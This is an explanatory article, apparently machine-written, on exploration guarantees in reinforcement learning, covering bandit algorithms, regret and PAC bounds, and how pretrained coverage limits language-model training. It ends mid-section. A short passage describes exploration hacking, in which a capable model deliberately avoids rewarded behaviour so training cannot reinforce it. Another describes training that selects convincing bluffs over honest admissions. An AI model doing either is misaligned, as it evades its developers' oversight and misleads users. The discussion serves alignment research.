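# Exploration guarantees in learning theory and their role in AI alignment training

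## What exploration means and what a guarantee about it states

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the learner, by scoring what it does with a numerical reward and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Programs have learned to play board games and video games this way, and developers now also use it on large language models that have already learned to predict text. Exploration means trying behaviour whose reward is still uncertain, in order to learn about it. An exploration guarantee is a proof or other evidence that the learner is not missing substantial reward because it left some behaviour untried.

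Exploration matters because reward can strengthen or weaken only behaviour that the learner has produced. A reward of 0.6 for one response does not show whether another would have earned 0.9. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use the example of a doctor, who sees how a patient responds to one treatment but not how the same patient would have responded to the others. Supervised learning does not have this problem, because every training example comes with its correct answer.

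Learning theorists and alignment researchers both care about exploration, but theorists use the word "guarantee" more strictly, to mean a theorem with stated assumptions. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend, weaker evidence would be enough, but researchers don't have that either. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ask for evidence that a model is not missing high reward from strategies it never explored, and they write that they do not yet know how to get it.

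### The reinforcement learning loop

In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) describe a learner that works in episodes of $H$ steps each. At step $t$ the learner observes a state $s_t$, whatever it can see of its situation. It picks an action $a_t$ using its policy $\pi$, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1 and moves to the next state $s_{t+1}$. After each episode, the learner uses what it has seen to adjust the policy. The value of a policy is the average total reward it earns per episode.

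*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this kind of learning is circular, because the policy determines which data come in and the data determine the next policy. The effects of an unlucky start can therefore persist, as a two-option example from Foster and Rakhlin shows. Option 1 always gives a reward of ½. Option 2 gives 1 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. Suppose the learner tries each option once and from then on picks whichever has the higher average so far. With probability ¼, the single trial of option 2 gives 0. The averages are then ½ and 0, so the learner picks option 1 in every later round and receives ¼ less per round, on average, than option 2 would give.

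More training does not help, because further rounds of option 1 give no information about option 2. The rule of picking the option with the best average so far would work well if the environment revealed both payoffs in every round.

### Training a language model as a one-step choice

For language models, theorists often shrink the loop to a single step. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, treat the prompt $x$ as the state and the whole response $y$ as one action. The model is the policy, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. A verifier or a human rater returns a reward for the pair. Training starts from a base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and aims to maximise

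$$J(\pi) - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average reward over prompts drawn from a fixed distribution $\rho$ and the responses $\pi$ gives to them. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the same prompts and responses. It is zero when $\pi$ and the base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ behave identically, and it grows as $\pi$ puts weight on responses that the base model rarely gives. The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The objective is meant to raise reward without letting the model drift too far from the base model.

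The policy that maximises this objective has a known form. It reweights the base model:

$$\pi^{\star}_{\beta}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The choice of $\beta$ partly determines what "the best policy" means before any learning takes place. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, any other answer earns 0, and the base model answers correctly once in a million attempts. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential factor is about 22,000, and the ideal policy still gives the correct answer only about 2% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is about 485 million, and the ideal policy gives the correct answer more than 99% of the time. Both percentages assume an optimiser that already knows the reward of every response. A learner that starts by sampling from the base model must first find the correct answer, which takes about a million draws on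 average.

The usual training methods show exactly where the dependence on sampling enters. Policy-gradient methods, which Foster and Rakhlin call the workhorse of deep reinforcement learning, move the network's weights in the direction

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big],$$

where $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward on that prompt. Training estimates this expectation from responses that the model has just generated. A response above the baseline becomes more likely and one below it less likely. A response outside the sample contributes no term at all. Its probability may still move, since probabilities must sum to one and the same weights produce every response, but that movement carries no information about what the missing response would have earned.

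Policy-gradient methods are widely used, but the mathematics behind them does not settle whether they explore enough. An exploration guarantee should establish that the data will cover the relevant states, but Foster and Rakhlin note that existing guarantees for these methods assume this coverage. They add that little is known about exploration with these methods outside small or linear problems.

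A model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and chance affects each choice. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration in current training comes mainly from this random sampling. Developers can adjust it with a temperature setting, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and with a bonus for keeping the policy random. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi call this passive exploration because nothing in the procedure seeks out novelty. Training this way has still produced impressive results in mathematics and coding, though *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether it achieves the full potential of reinforcement learning.

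Best-of-N draws $N$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one that scores highest. It does not change the model's weights, so it can find only responses that come up when sampling from the unchanged model. A response with probability $p$ appears among the $N$ with probability $1 - (1-p)^N$.

### Regret, sample complexity and a guarantee read aloud

Theorists measure the cost of poor exploration in two main ways. Let $V^{\star}$ be the value of the best policy and $V^{\pi_k}$ the value of the policy that the learner follows in episode $k$. The regret after $T$ episodes is

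$$R(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \big(V^{\star} - V^{\pi_k}\big),$$

the reward lost, summed over training, compared with following the best policy from the start. In the two-option example a stuck learner's regret is roughly $T/4$ and grows in proportion to $T$. A useful regret bound shows that $R(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

Sample complexity asks something closer to what an engineer would ask. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, put it as how much data an agent must collect to learn successfully. In symbols, it is the smallest $n$ for which

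$$\Pr\big(V^{\star} - V^{\hat{\pi}_n} \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\hat{\pi}_n$ is the policy that the learner delivers after $n$ trials. A learner with a bound of this kind is "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

Neither regret nor the PAC count of mistakes determines the other. A regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes could mean 100 complete failures or a loss of 0.01 in every episode, a difference that would matter in drug testing. Dann and colleagues prove that a learner with an excellent regret bound may keep making serious mistakes forever, though less and less often. They also show that a PAC learner may perform $\varepsilon/2$ worse than the best policy in every episode, and many PAC algorithms do this because they stop learning once they reach the target. They propose a stricter criterion that counts mistakes at all levels of $\varepsilon$ at once.

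Under a typical guarantee, the policy after $n$ trials is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in its class with probability $1 - \delta$. Each part of this statement leaves something unspecified.

The probability $1 - \delta$ concerns the randomness of the training run, meaning which prompts came up, which responses the learner sampled and how noisy the rewards were. It is not the chance that the finished model answers a given question well. In the general pattern that *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) draws from the theory, the number of trials $n$ grows with $\log(1/\delta)$ and with $1/\varepsilon^2$. Tightening $\delta$ from 1% to 0.01% therefore only doubles the logarithmic factor, while improving accuracy by halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many trials.

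The $n$ trials are usually requests for a reward, such as ratings by a person or runs of a proof checker. Computation is measured separately. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi count reward requests separately from samples drawn from the model. An algorithm can need few reward requests even when no one knows how to run it in reasonable time.

The $\varepsilon$ bounds the average gap in reward from the best policy over the distribution of training prompts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that fails completely on one prompt in a hundred and is perfect on the rest is within 0.01 of the best. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts from a different distribution without a further assumption that connects the two distributions.

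"The best in its class" means the best policy that the chosen model can represent. The theorems typically assume that this class contains the best policy overall. That assumption is hard to verify for a large neural network, and Steier warns that applying a bound for linear models to the features of an arbitrary deep network can produce misleading confidence. Even when a bound holds, the learned policy can be poor if the class contains no good policies.

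"Best" here means best by the reward used in training. The guarantee applies in the same way whether that reward comes from a fallible rater or a proof checker, because the mathematics uses only the numbers they produce. If the rater scores confident errors above correct but hesitant answers, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best is one that earns nearly the highest possible reward by giving confident errors.

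### A lock with twenty steps

Foster and Rakhlin use a "combination lock" to show how badly random exploration can fail. The learner starts at one end of a chain and has two choices at each step. The good choice moves it one link forward, and the bad choice sends it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. Only the good choice at the last link brings a reward.

A learner that chooses at random opens a 20-step lock with probability $1/2^{20}$, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. Until the first success, every attempt scores zero, so the policy-gradient estimate is also zero and the policy does not change. The chance of half a million failures in a row is about 62%, so after that many attempts the policy will probably be the one it began with. A 40-step lock would take about 1.1 trillion attempts on average. Past some length, training stops working altogether rather than slowing gradually,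 and a run that has found no reward looks exactly like a run on a task that offers none.

A more systematic learner notes where each attempt went wrong and makes the other choice there next time, so it opens the 20-step lock after at most 20 failures. Foster and Rakhlin show that general algorithms can achieve similar savings, with the number of attempts growing only polynomially in the number of steps. But the saving depends on the lock having only 22 distinct situations, each of which the learner can recognise when it returns.

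A learner gets no such help when a language model's whole response is treated as one step. The response gets a single score, and no dead end shows which token was wrong. Each of the 1,048,576 sequences is then a separate action. If only one earns a reward and nothing links it to the rest, even a learner that never repeats itself needs about 524,000 attempts on average. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi make the general point that, without further assumptions, a learner can do no better than search the whole space of responses, which grows exponentially with their length. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes the same problem in practice for reasoning tasks, where only the final answer earns a reward and a model must find rare, coherent chains of steps before it can properly begin to learn.

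In practice, language models avoid this problem because they do not start by choosing at random. A base model that makes the right choice 90% of the time at each step opens the 20-step lock about once in eight attempts. One that is right 10% of the time opens it once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

The lock example also applies to alignment. Suppose a model cannot verify its own proof, and the honest response is to admit it. The raters would give that admission full marks and a confident bluff 0.4. If the model only ever samples bluffs, the raters never see an admission, and training selects the most convincing bluff. Training fails even though the reward is correct, because it cannot reward an honest answer that the model never gives, or penalise a harmful one.

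An exploration guarantee limits how much reward the learner is missing, so it applies to the absent honest answer, which would have earned more, but it may not rule out a rare harmful answer. If the model gives a harmful answer once in ten million responses, that answer has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a million training samples. It also lowers the average reward so little that the policy can still satisfy any ordinary bound on $\varepsilon$.

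Researchers disagree about where enough exploration should come from and whether more is always better. Some build thorough exploration into the algorithm, chiefly through optimism, which means acting as if each uncertain option were as good as the data allow. Others argue that for language models, what can be explored depends largely on the pretrained model's coverage, the probability it already gives to good responses. Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment training by debate needs an exploration guarantee, mainly because a capable model might engage in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding certain rewarded behaviour so that training does not reinforce it. Still others argue that a learner should not try everything, since some trials, like a harmful treatment in a clinic, do more harm than the knowledge justifies.

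## The view that thorough exploration can be built into the algorithm

Many learning theorists think a designer can prove, before anyone runs an algorithm, that it will explore adequately. On this view, a learner that never opens the 20-step lock has a design fault, and a better design comes with a theorem that limits how much reward it can miss. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) point out in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that almost all reinforcement learning algorithms with polynomial bounds on sample complexity rely on optimism. An optimistic learner tries the option that looks best on the most hopeful reading of the data. If the option turns out to be that good, the learner earns a high reward. If it doesn't, the trial lowers the estimate, so the learner can't keep making the same mistake for long.

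### Optimism with a handful of options

The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slot machines. There are several options with unknown average rewards, the learner picks one per round, and no choice affects later rounds. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule for this problem named UCB1, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". UCB1 tries every option once. From then on, in round $t$, it picks the option $i$ with the highest index

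$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average reward from option $i$ so far and $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has tried it. The square root is large for an option with few trials, and it keeps growing slowly while the learner neglects that option.

This is enough to get the learner out of the two-option trap, in which option 1 always gives a reward of ½ and the better option 2 happens to give 0 on its only trial. UCB1 picks option 1 in round 3, when its index is 1.98 and option 2's is 1.48, and again in round 4, when the indices are 1.68 and 1.67. In round 5 the index of option 1 is down to 1.54 and that of option 2 is up to 1.79, so the learner returns to option 2, which a greedy learner would never have tried again.

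The square root also has the right size for a proof. By a standard inequality due to Hoeffding, the average of $n_i$ rewards between 0 and 1 falls short of the true mean by more than this amount with probability at most $t^{-4}$, and the same holds for overshooting. So the index of the best option is almost always at least its true mean, and the index of a worse option is almost always at most its true mean plus twice the square root. Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the two means. Leaving aside the rare failures, UCB1 can pick the worse option only while

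$$2\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}} \ge \Delta_i, \qquad \text{that is, while} \qquad n_i \le \frac{8 \ln t}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

Each such pick costs $\Delta_i$. Adding up the costs, and a small constant for the failures, Auer and colleagues get a bound on expected regret after any number $T$ of rounds:

$$R(T) \le \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i > 0} \frac{8 \ln T}{\Delta_i} + \Big(1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\sum_i \Delta_i.$$

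With two options, a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 920, while a greedy learner stuck on the worse option loses 10,000. Ten times as many rounds would add 90,000 to the greedy learner's loss and only 184 to the bound.

The bound is less useful when options are close together. With a gap of 0.01, it comes to about 9,200 over the same 100,000 rounds, although choosing the worse option every time would lose only 1,000. The bound falls below the loss from always choosing the worse option only after about 1.1 million rounds. However, Auer and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Lai and Robbins that, under mild conditions, any strategy's regret must eventually grow at least logarithmically. If the two options give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and 0 otherwise, Lai and Robbins's formula gives a loss of roughly 57 at 100,000 rounds. UCB1's bound also grows logarithmically,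 but with a much larger constant.

Random exploration does fairly well here too. Suppose a learner follows the ε-greedy rule, picking at random 10% of the time and otherwise choosing the option with the best average. Once it has identified the better of two options with a gap of 0.1, it loses about 500 over 100,000 rounds, which is less than UCB1's bound. But because it never stops picking at random, it would lose 50,000 over ten million rounds, while UCB1's bound is about 1,290. Auer and colleagues also tested a version whose random picks become rarer over time. With optimal tuning it performed best on almost all of their seven test problems, but with poor tuning its performance deteriorated quickly. They had also set one of its parameters using the true gap, which a real learner wouldn't know. A modified UCB1 did about as well in most cases without such help. It also beat the original UCB1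 in nearly every experiment, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

### From single choices to long sequences

The case for designed exploration is much stronger when rewards depend on a sequence of choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* shows that in a lock-like chain of $S$ states with $A$ actions each, an ε-greedy learner has at least a one-half probability of needing on the order of $A^S$ exploratory moves to find a good policy. Trying the less familiar action in each state isn't enough, because the learner also has to reach the unfamiliar states.

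Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, solved the problem with the algorithm E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"). Earlier results for general many-step problems guaranteed only that a learner would converge eventually, for instance if it visited every state infinitely often. E3 reaches near-optimal reward within a number of actions that is polynomial in the number of states, the time horizon and the required accuracy.

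In an unfamiliar state, E3 takes the action it has tried least often there. After enough visits, its estimates of the state's rewards and transitions are reliable, and it marks the state as known. Whenever it arrives in a known state, it builds a model of the known states, with all other states merged into one, and computes two plans. The first earns as much reward as possible without leaving the known states, and the second has the best chance of reaching an unknown state. E3 follows the first plan if that plan's value is close enough to the best achievable, and the second otherwise.

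Kearns and Singh prove that one of the two plans must work. Suppose the best policy earns at least $\alpha$ more than any plan confined to the map. It must earn that extra reward on paths that leave the map, and no path can earn more than some maximum $G$, so it leaves with probability at least $\alpha/G$. So some plan leaves with at least that probability, and E3 can compute it from the map. Each escape adds a visit to an unfamiliar state. There are finitely many states, and each becomes known after a limited number of visits, so the escapes must eventually stop, and the learner then behaves near-optimally. The learner can tell from its map whether it has explored enough.

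*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) does this with one plan instead of two. Its algorithm, R-MAX, begins with a deliberately false model in which every action in every state gives the maximum reward and leads to an imaginary state that keeps giving it. The learner computes the best plan for this model and follows it. After enough trials of an action in a state, R-MAX replaces the false entry with the observed reward and transition frequencies, and plans again. If the model predicts a high reward for a plan, either the plan is good or the prediction depends on actions that haven't been tried enough, in which case following the plan leads the learner to try them. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that R-MAX comes close to the best achievable reward in a polynomial number of steps, with a chosen probability. They add that the result is mainly of interest where every state remains reachable from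 every other, so the learner can recover from any mistake.

On the 20-step lock, suppose R-MAX treats each action's effect as fixed, so that a single trial is enough. In the first episode, it assumes both choices at the first link are perfect and picks one. Say it gets through a few links by luck and then hits the dead end. In the next episode, it takes the untried choice at the first link, even though it has already found the way forward, because it assumes an untried choice nearby will bring reward sooner than one further on. Each failed episode rules out one of the 20 wrong choices, so R-MAX opens the lock within about two dozen episodes, allowing a couple for testing the dead end itself.

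The general theorem is far weaker than this. If transitions can be random, R-MAX needs many trials before it treats an entry as known, and the number required by the proof grows with the cube of (states × horizon / tolerance). For 22 states, 20 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, that is more than five trillion trials per entry. Random guessing would open this lock long before R-MAX had completed the trials for the first link.

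Azar and colleagues nearly completed the theory for problems of this size with UCBVI, which combines the UCB1 index with planning. Before each episode, the learner estimates the transition probabilities from its counts and works backwards from the last step to compute the value of every action in every state. It adds a bonus to each value, which in the simplest version is proportional to $H/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $N(s,a)$ is how many times the learner has taken action $a$ in state $s$. An untried action gets the highest possible value, $H$. The learner then takes the highest-valued action at each step. Because each value depends on the values of later steps, a poorly explored state raises the value of every action that leads towards it.

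A refined version, whose bonus depends on how much the value of the next state varies, has regret after $T$ episodes of

$$R(T) = \tilde{O}\big(H\sqrt{SAT}\big)$$

with high probability, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. (Azar and colleagues count single steps instead of episodes, so their formula looks slightly different.) The bound takes this form once $T$ is large enough. It also matches the known lower bound: up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee less regret on all problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Theorists can thus say how much exploration such problems require and name an algorithm that needs little more.

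These results describe how the amount of exploration needed grows with the size of the problem, and they may not be useful for a small problem. With the constants that Azar and colleagues prove and a 1% chance of failure, the bound for the 20-step lock allows the learner to fail in every episode for more than a trillion episodes. For a 60-step lock, the bound rules out constant failure after about 200 trillion episodes, while random guessing takes about $10^{18}$ attempts on average. The bound is better than guessing for the longer lock only because it grows polynomially with the number of steps, while the time needed for guessing grows exponentially. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, as R-MAX does when one trial is enough.

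### Replacing the count of states

Kearns and Singh noted that their work requires the learner to observe the state and the number of states to be manageable. Text fails the second condition, since there are about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If each partial text is a state, UCBVI's bound is uninformative until the number of episodes exceeds that figure, and the matching lower bound means that no other algorithm can do much better on every such problem. The counts would also be useless, because almost every text would have a count of zero or one. The bonuses would therefore never shrink, and optimism would amount to trying one new text after another.

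Any guarantee for text must therefore let the learner draw conclusions about situations it has never seen. This is routine in supervised learning, where the learner chooses from a class of $N$ candidate functions and the data it needs grow with $\log N$, regardless of the number of possible inputs. This scaling does not hold in reinforcement learning, where the data depend on the learner's own policy. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) gives a lower bound on the order of $A^H$ episodes that holds even when $\log N$ is small. For example, in a 20-step lock that gives only a final score, $\log N$ is about 14, but each failed attempt eliminates just one of the $2^{20}$ candidates.

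Theorists responded by looking for structure that makes one trial informative about many candidates. Jiang and colleagues proposed a measure of this called the Bellman rank. Each candidate $f$ is a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. A correct value function must agree with itself from one step to the next. If it predicts 0.8 now, then the immediate reward plus its prediction at the next step should average 0.8. The Bellman error measures the disagreement:

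$$\mathcal{E}(f, \pi, h) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_h, a_h) - r_h - f(x_{h+1}, a_{h+1})\big].$$

Here the learner follows policy $\pi$ until it reaches situation $x_h$ at step $h$, and then takes the actions that $f$ rates highest. Each step has a table with a row for every candidate and a column for every policy that a candidate recommends. The Bellman rank $M$ is the largest matrix rank among these tables. If $M$ is 10, every column in a table is a linear combination of the same 10 columns, so a candidate that passes the tests in those 10 columns passes every test in the table.

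Their algorithm, OLIVE, combines this structure with optimism. In each round it picks the remaining candidate that predicts the most reward, follows that candidate's policy for some episodes and compares the reward it receives with the prediction. If the two agree, it stops. If not, the prediction must be wrong at some step, and OLIVE discards every candidate with a large Bellman error in the situations the policy reaches at that step. Each such round adds a test that is linearly independent of the earlier tests at the same step, so, apart from sampling error, there can be at most $M$ such rounds per step.

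Optimism is essential here because self-consistency alone proves little. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a problem where one action always pays 0 and another always pays 1. A candidate that predicts 0 for both, and breaks the tie in favour of the worthless action, will find its predictions confirmed every time. OLIVE avoids this trap because it first tests the candidate that promises more. It finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability $1-\delta$, using at most about

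$$\frac{M^2 H^3 A}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

episodes, up to constants and further logarithmic factors. The number of possible situations does not appear. In a game that the learner sees as raw pixels, there may be an astronomical number of images but only a few hundred positions, and in suitable models of such a game the Bellman rank is at most the number of positions.

Another measure asks how widely the learner could possibly have to look. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, took it from the study of learning from fixed datasets, where success depends on whether the data cover what any policy might encounter. They define the coverability coefficient as

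$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\,\max_{\pi, h, x, a}\,\frac{d^{\pi}_h(x,a)}{\mu_h(x,a)},$$

where $d^{\pi}_h(x,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches situation $x$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$, and $\mu$ is a single distribution of data. A coefficient of 50 means that some dataset exists in which every pair of situation and action is at most 50 times rarer than under any policy in the class.

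Surprisingly, the learner doesn't need this dataset, or any idea what it would contain. Xie and colleagues analyse an existing optimistic algorithm, GOLF, which keeps all the candidates that fit the data nearly as well as possible and acts on the one that predicts the highest return. Its regret after $T$ episodes is on the order of $H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,T\,\log(TH|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)\,\log T}$, where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidates. The result does require that a dataset covering every policy in the class exists. A dataset covering only the best policy is not enough to make exploration efficient. This is unsurprising, because the best policy's own data always cover it, so every problem would meet that condition.

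The coverability coefficient can be large for text. If a whole response counts as one action, and the class contains a policy for each of the $n$ possible responses that always gives that response, then the coefficient is at least $n$, because any distribution over $n$ responses gives at least one of them a probability of $1/n$ or less. For 100-token responses, $n$ is again about $10^{470}$. The coefficient becomes manageable only if the policies in the class concentrate on a much smaller set of responses, and a theorist would have to explain where that restriction comes from.

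The most ambitious measure is the decision-estimation coefficient, which *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) presents as both necessary and sufficient for sample-efficient learning. It applies to bandits, many-step problems and other forms of interactive learning. The learner has a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate models, each a full description of how the environment responds, and a current best estimate $\bar{M}$. It chooses a probability distribution $p$ over policies to try next. The coefficient is

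$$\mathrm{dec}_{\gamma} = \min_{p}\,\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}\Big[V^{\star}_M - V^{\pi}_M - \gamma\, D^2\big(M(\pi), \bar{M}(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

The difference $V^{\star}_M - V^{\pi}_M$ is the reward lost by trying $\pi$ if $M$ is true. The Hellinger distance $D$ measures how much the predictions of $M$ and the current estimate differ for that trial, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to such evidence. If the coefficient is small, the learner can always choose its next trial so that it either loses little or gets strong evidence about which model is true.

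The Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm repeatedly solves this minimisation and acts on the answer. For a finite class its regret is at most roughly $T \cdot \mathrm{dec}_{\gamma} + \gamma \log|\mathcal{M}|$, where $\mathrm{dec}_{\gamma}$ is the largest coefficient over possible estimates. In a bandit with $A$ options the coefficient is on the order of $A/\gamma$, and the best choice of $\gamma$ then gives regret of about $\sqrt{AT\log|\mathcal{M}|}$. Foster and Rakhlin point out that the coefficient both determines how much the learner should explore and yields a lower bound on regret that applies to every algorithm.

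A learner that values information as well as reward can succeed where an optimistic learner fails. For example, a lock might have a million combinations and a help button that gives no reward but displays the right combination. An optimistic learner knows that the button gives no reward, while any untried combination might, so it never presses the button and needs about half a million attempts on average. A learner that also values information presses the button once and then enters the combination it displays.

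The coefficient predicts the number of trials less exactly than "necessary and sufficient" suggests. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) identifies several gaps between the original upper and lower bounds and leaves one open, which comes from the trials needed to estimate the model. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) adds that, because of this gap, both bounds may depend on the problem's dimension incorrectly. For large models, estimation could account for a large part of the total number of trials.

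### The truth has to be among the candidates

All of these theorems assume realizability, meaning that the class contains the truth or something that behaves like it. For value functions, this means that one candidate correctly predicts the reward that follows from each action under the best policy. Jiang and colleagues make a slightly weaker assumption, that some candidate's predictions are self-consistent under every policy derived from the class. Their guarantee compares the learner with the best such candidate, and it weakens gradually if the candidate is only approximately consistent. The decision-estimation results require the true model to be in $\mathcal{M}$.

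Xie and colleagues assume completeness in addition to realizability. Completeness means that if the learner takes any candidate in the class, right or wrong, and computes what its predictions for the next step imply about the current step, the resulting function is also in the class. A designer can't meet this condition simply by using a bigger network, because every candidate added to the class produces a new function that must also belong to it.

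The assumption matters for exploration because optimistic learners decide what to ignore by eliminating candidates. OLIVE is safe because it never discards a consistent candidate, apart from sampling errors that the theorem allows for. If no candidate in the class assigns the correct value to some untried behaviour, the learner may eliminate every candidate that assigns it a high value and settle on one that assigns it too low a value. In the example of the model that could admit that it cannot verify its proof, if no candidate can represent that raters would reward this admission, the learner may treat the admission as not worth trying, and its data would not reveal the mistake.

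### The cost of computing what to try

The main objection to this programme is that a learner may need little data and still be impossible to run. OLIVE has to go through all the candidate value functions, which Jiang and colleagues call its biggest drawback and the reason they could not test it empirically. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. The sample bound depends on the logarithm of that number, about 11 billion, which is already a large factor, but the computation grows with the number itself. GOLF similarly has to find the most optimistic candidate among all those that fit the data.

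Better programming will not always remove this obstacle. In a problem where the best achievable values are linear functions of a few known features, a polynomial number of trials is enough to learn a good policy. But *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm can learn one in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which few computer scientists believe. It would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The result holds even when there are only a few actions and each always has the same effect. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) uses a stronger hypothesis to show that the running time must grow exponentially with the number of features and the horizon. Linear regression, the corresponding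 problem in supervised learning, can be solved quickly on a laptop.

Theorists can reasonably reply that these are worst-case results and don't apply to every useful class of problems. In each episode, UCBVI needs about as much computation as solving a problem whose rules are already known. Training neural networks is also intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent usually works. Perhaps an approximate search for optimistic candidates would work just as well. Theorists are still working out which problems are hard, as the title of *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) suggests.

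The comparison with gradient descent is only partly reassuring, because a failure of approximate search can be harder to detect. When supervised training fails, the developer sees errors on held-out examples. If an approximate search misses the most optimistic candidate, the learner leaves some behaviour untried, and its results may not show that anything better existed. The theorem rules out this kind of failure only when the search is exact.

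Practical training uses none of these algorithms in full. Jiang and colleagues observed in 2016 that the well-known systems for Atari games and Go mostly explored with simple heuristics such as ε-greedy, and that more advanced strategies often needed strong domain knowledge and a lot of data. Some researchers now add novelty bonuses to the random sampling used in language-model training. This approach is based on the idea of optimism but lacks the guarantee of the theorem that justified it.

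## The view that the pretrained model decides what can be explored

Most algorithms with exploration guarantees start without any prior training, but a language model has already learned from its pretraining text to write grammatical sentences, working code and plausible proofs. Some theorists conclude that the base model, more than the training algorithm, determines what exploration can feasibly find. They accept that optimism can reduce the number of reward requests, but argue that in practice the base model still has to produce the responses worth testing.

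Suppose a base model gives the correct response to some prompt with probability one in a million, and training samples a batch of 16 responses each time the prompt comes up. About one batch in 62,500 will contain the correct response. After 1,000 batches, the chance that the model has produced it at least once is about 1.6%, and if every other response receives no reward, the model has probably learned nothing from this prompt. With the same training algorithm but a base probability of one in a hundred, about one batch in seven would contain the correct response.

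### The coverage coefficient

Foster and colleagues summarise a base model's coverage in one number, the coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y}\, \frac{\pi^{\star}_{\beta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi^{\star}_{\beta}$ is the policy that earns the most reward after the KL penalty, and the maximum runs over all prompts and responses. A coefficient of 1,000 means that no response is more than 1,000 times as likely under this ideal policy as under the base model. Informally, it is the number of responses one has to draw from the base model before a high reward turns up by chance. (The coverability coefficient has the same symbol, but it compares every policy in a class with the best possible dataset. The coverage coefficient compares one policy with one model.)

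If a correct response with a base probability of one in a million earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the coefficient is about 21,550 for $\beta = 0.1$ and about 998,000 for $\beta = 0.05$. The coefficient never exceeds $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, because reweighting the base model by $\exp(r/\beta)$ can't multiply any response's probability by more than that. A developer can therefore make the coefficient small by choosing a large $\beta$, but only because this keeps the ideal policy close to the base model.

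### Fewer ratings, but not fewer samples

In the results that follow, $T_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the number of reward requests and $T_{\mathrm{comp}}$ the number of samples that the learner draws from a model. Foster and colleagues study linear softmax policies, which have the form

$$\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta\big).$$

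The features $\phi(x,y)$ are $d$ numbers that describe a response, and training adjusts only the $d$ weights in $\theta$. This is roughly like training the last layer of a network and freezing the rest. The learner sees a response's features once it has sampled that response.

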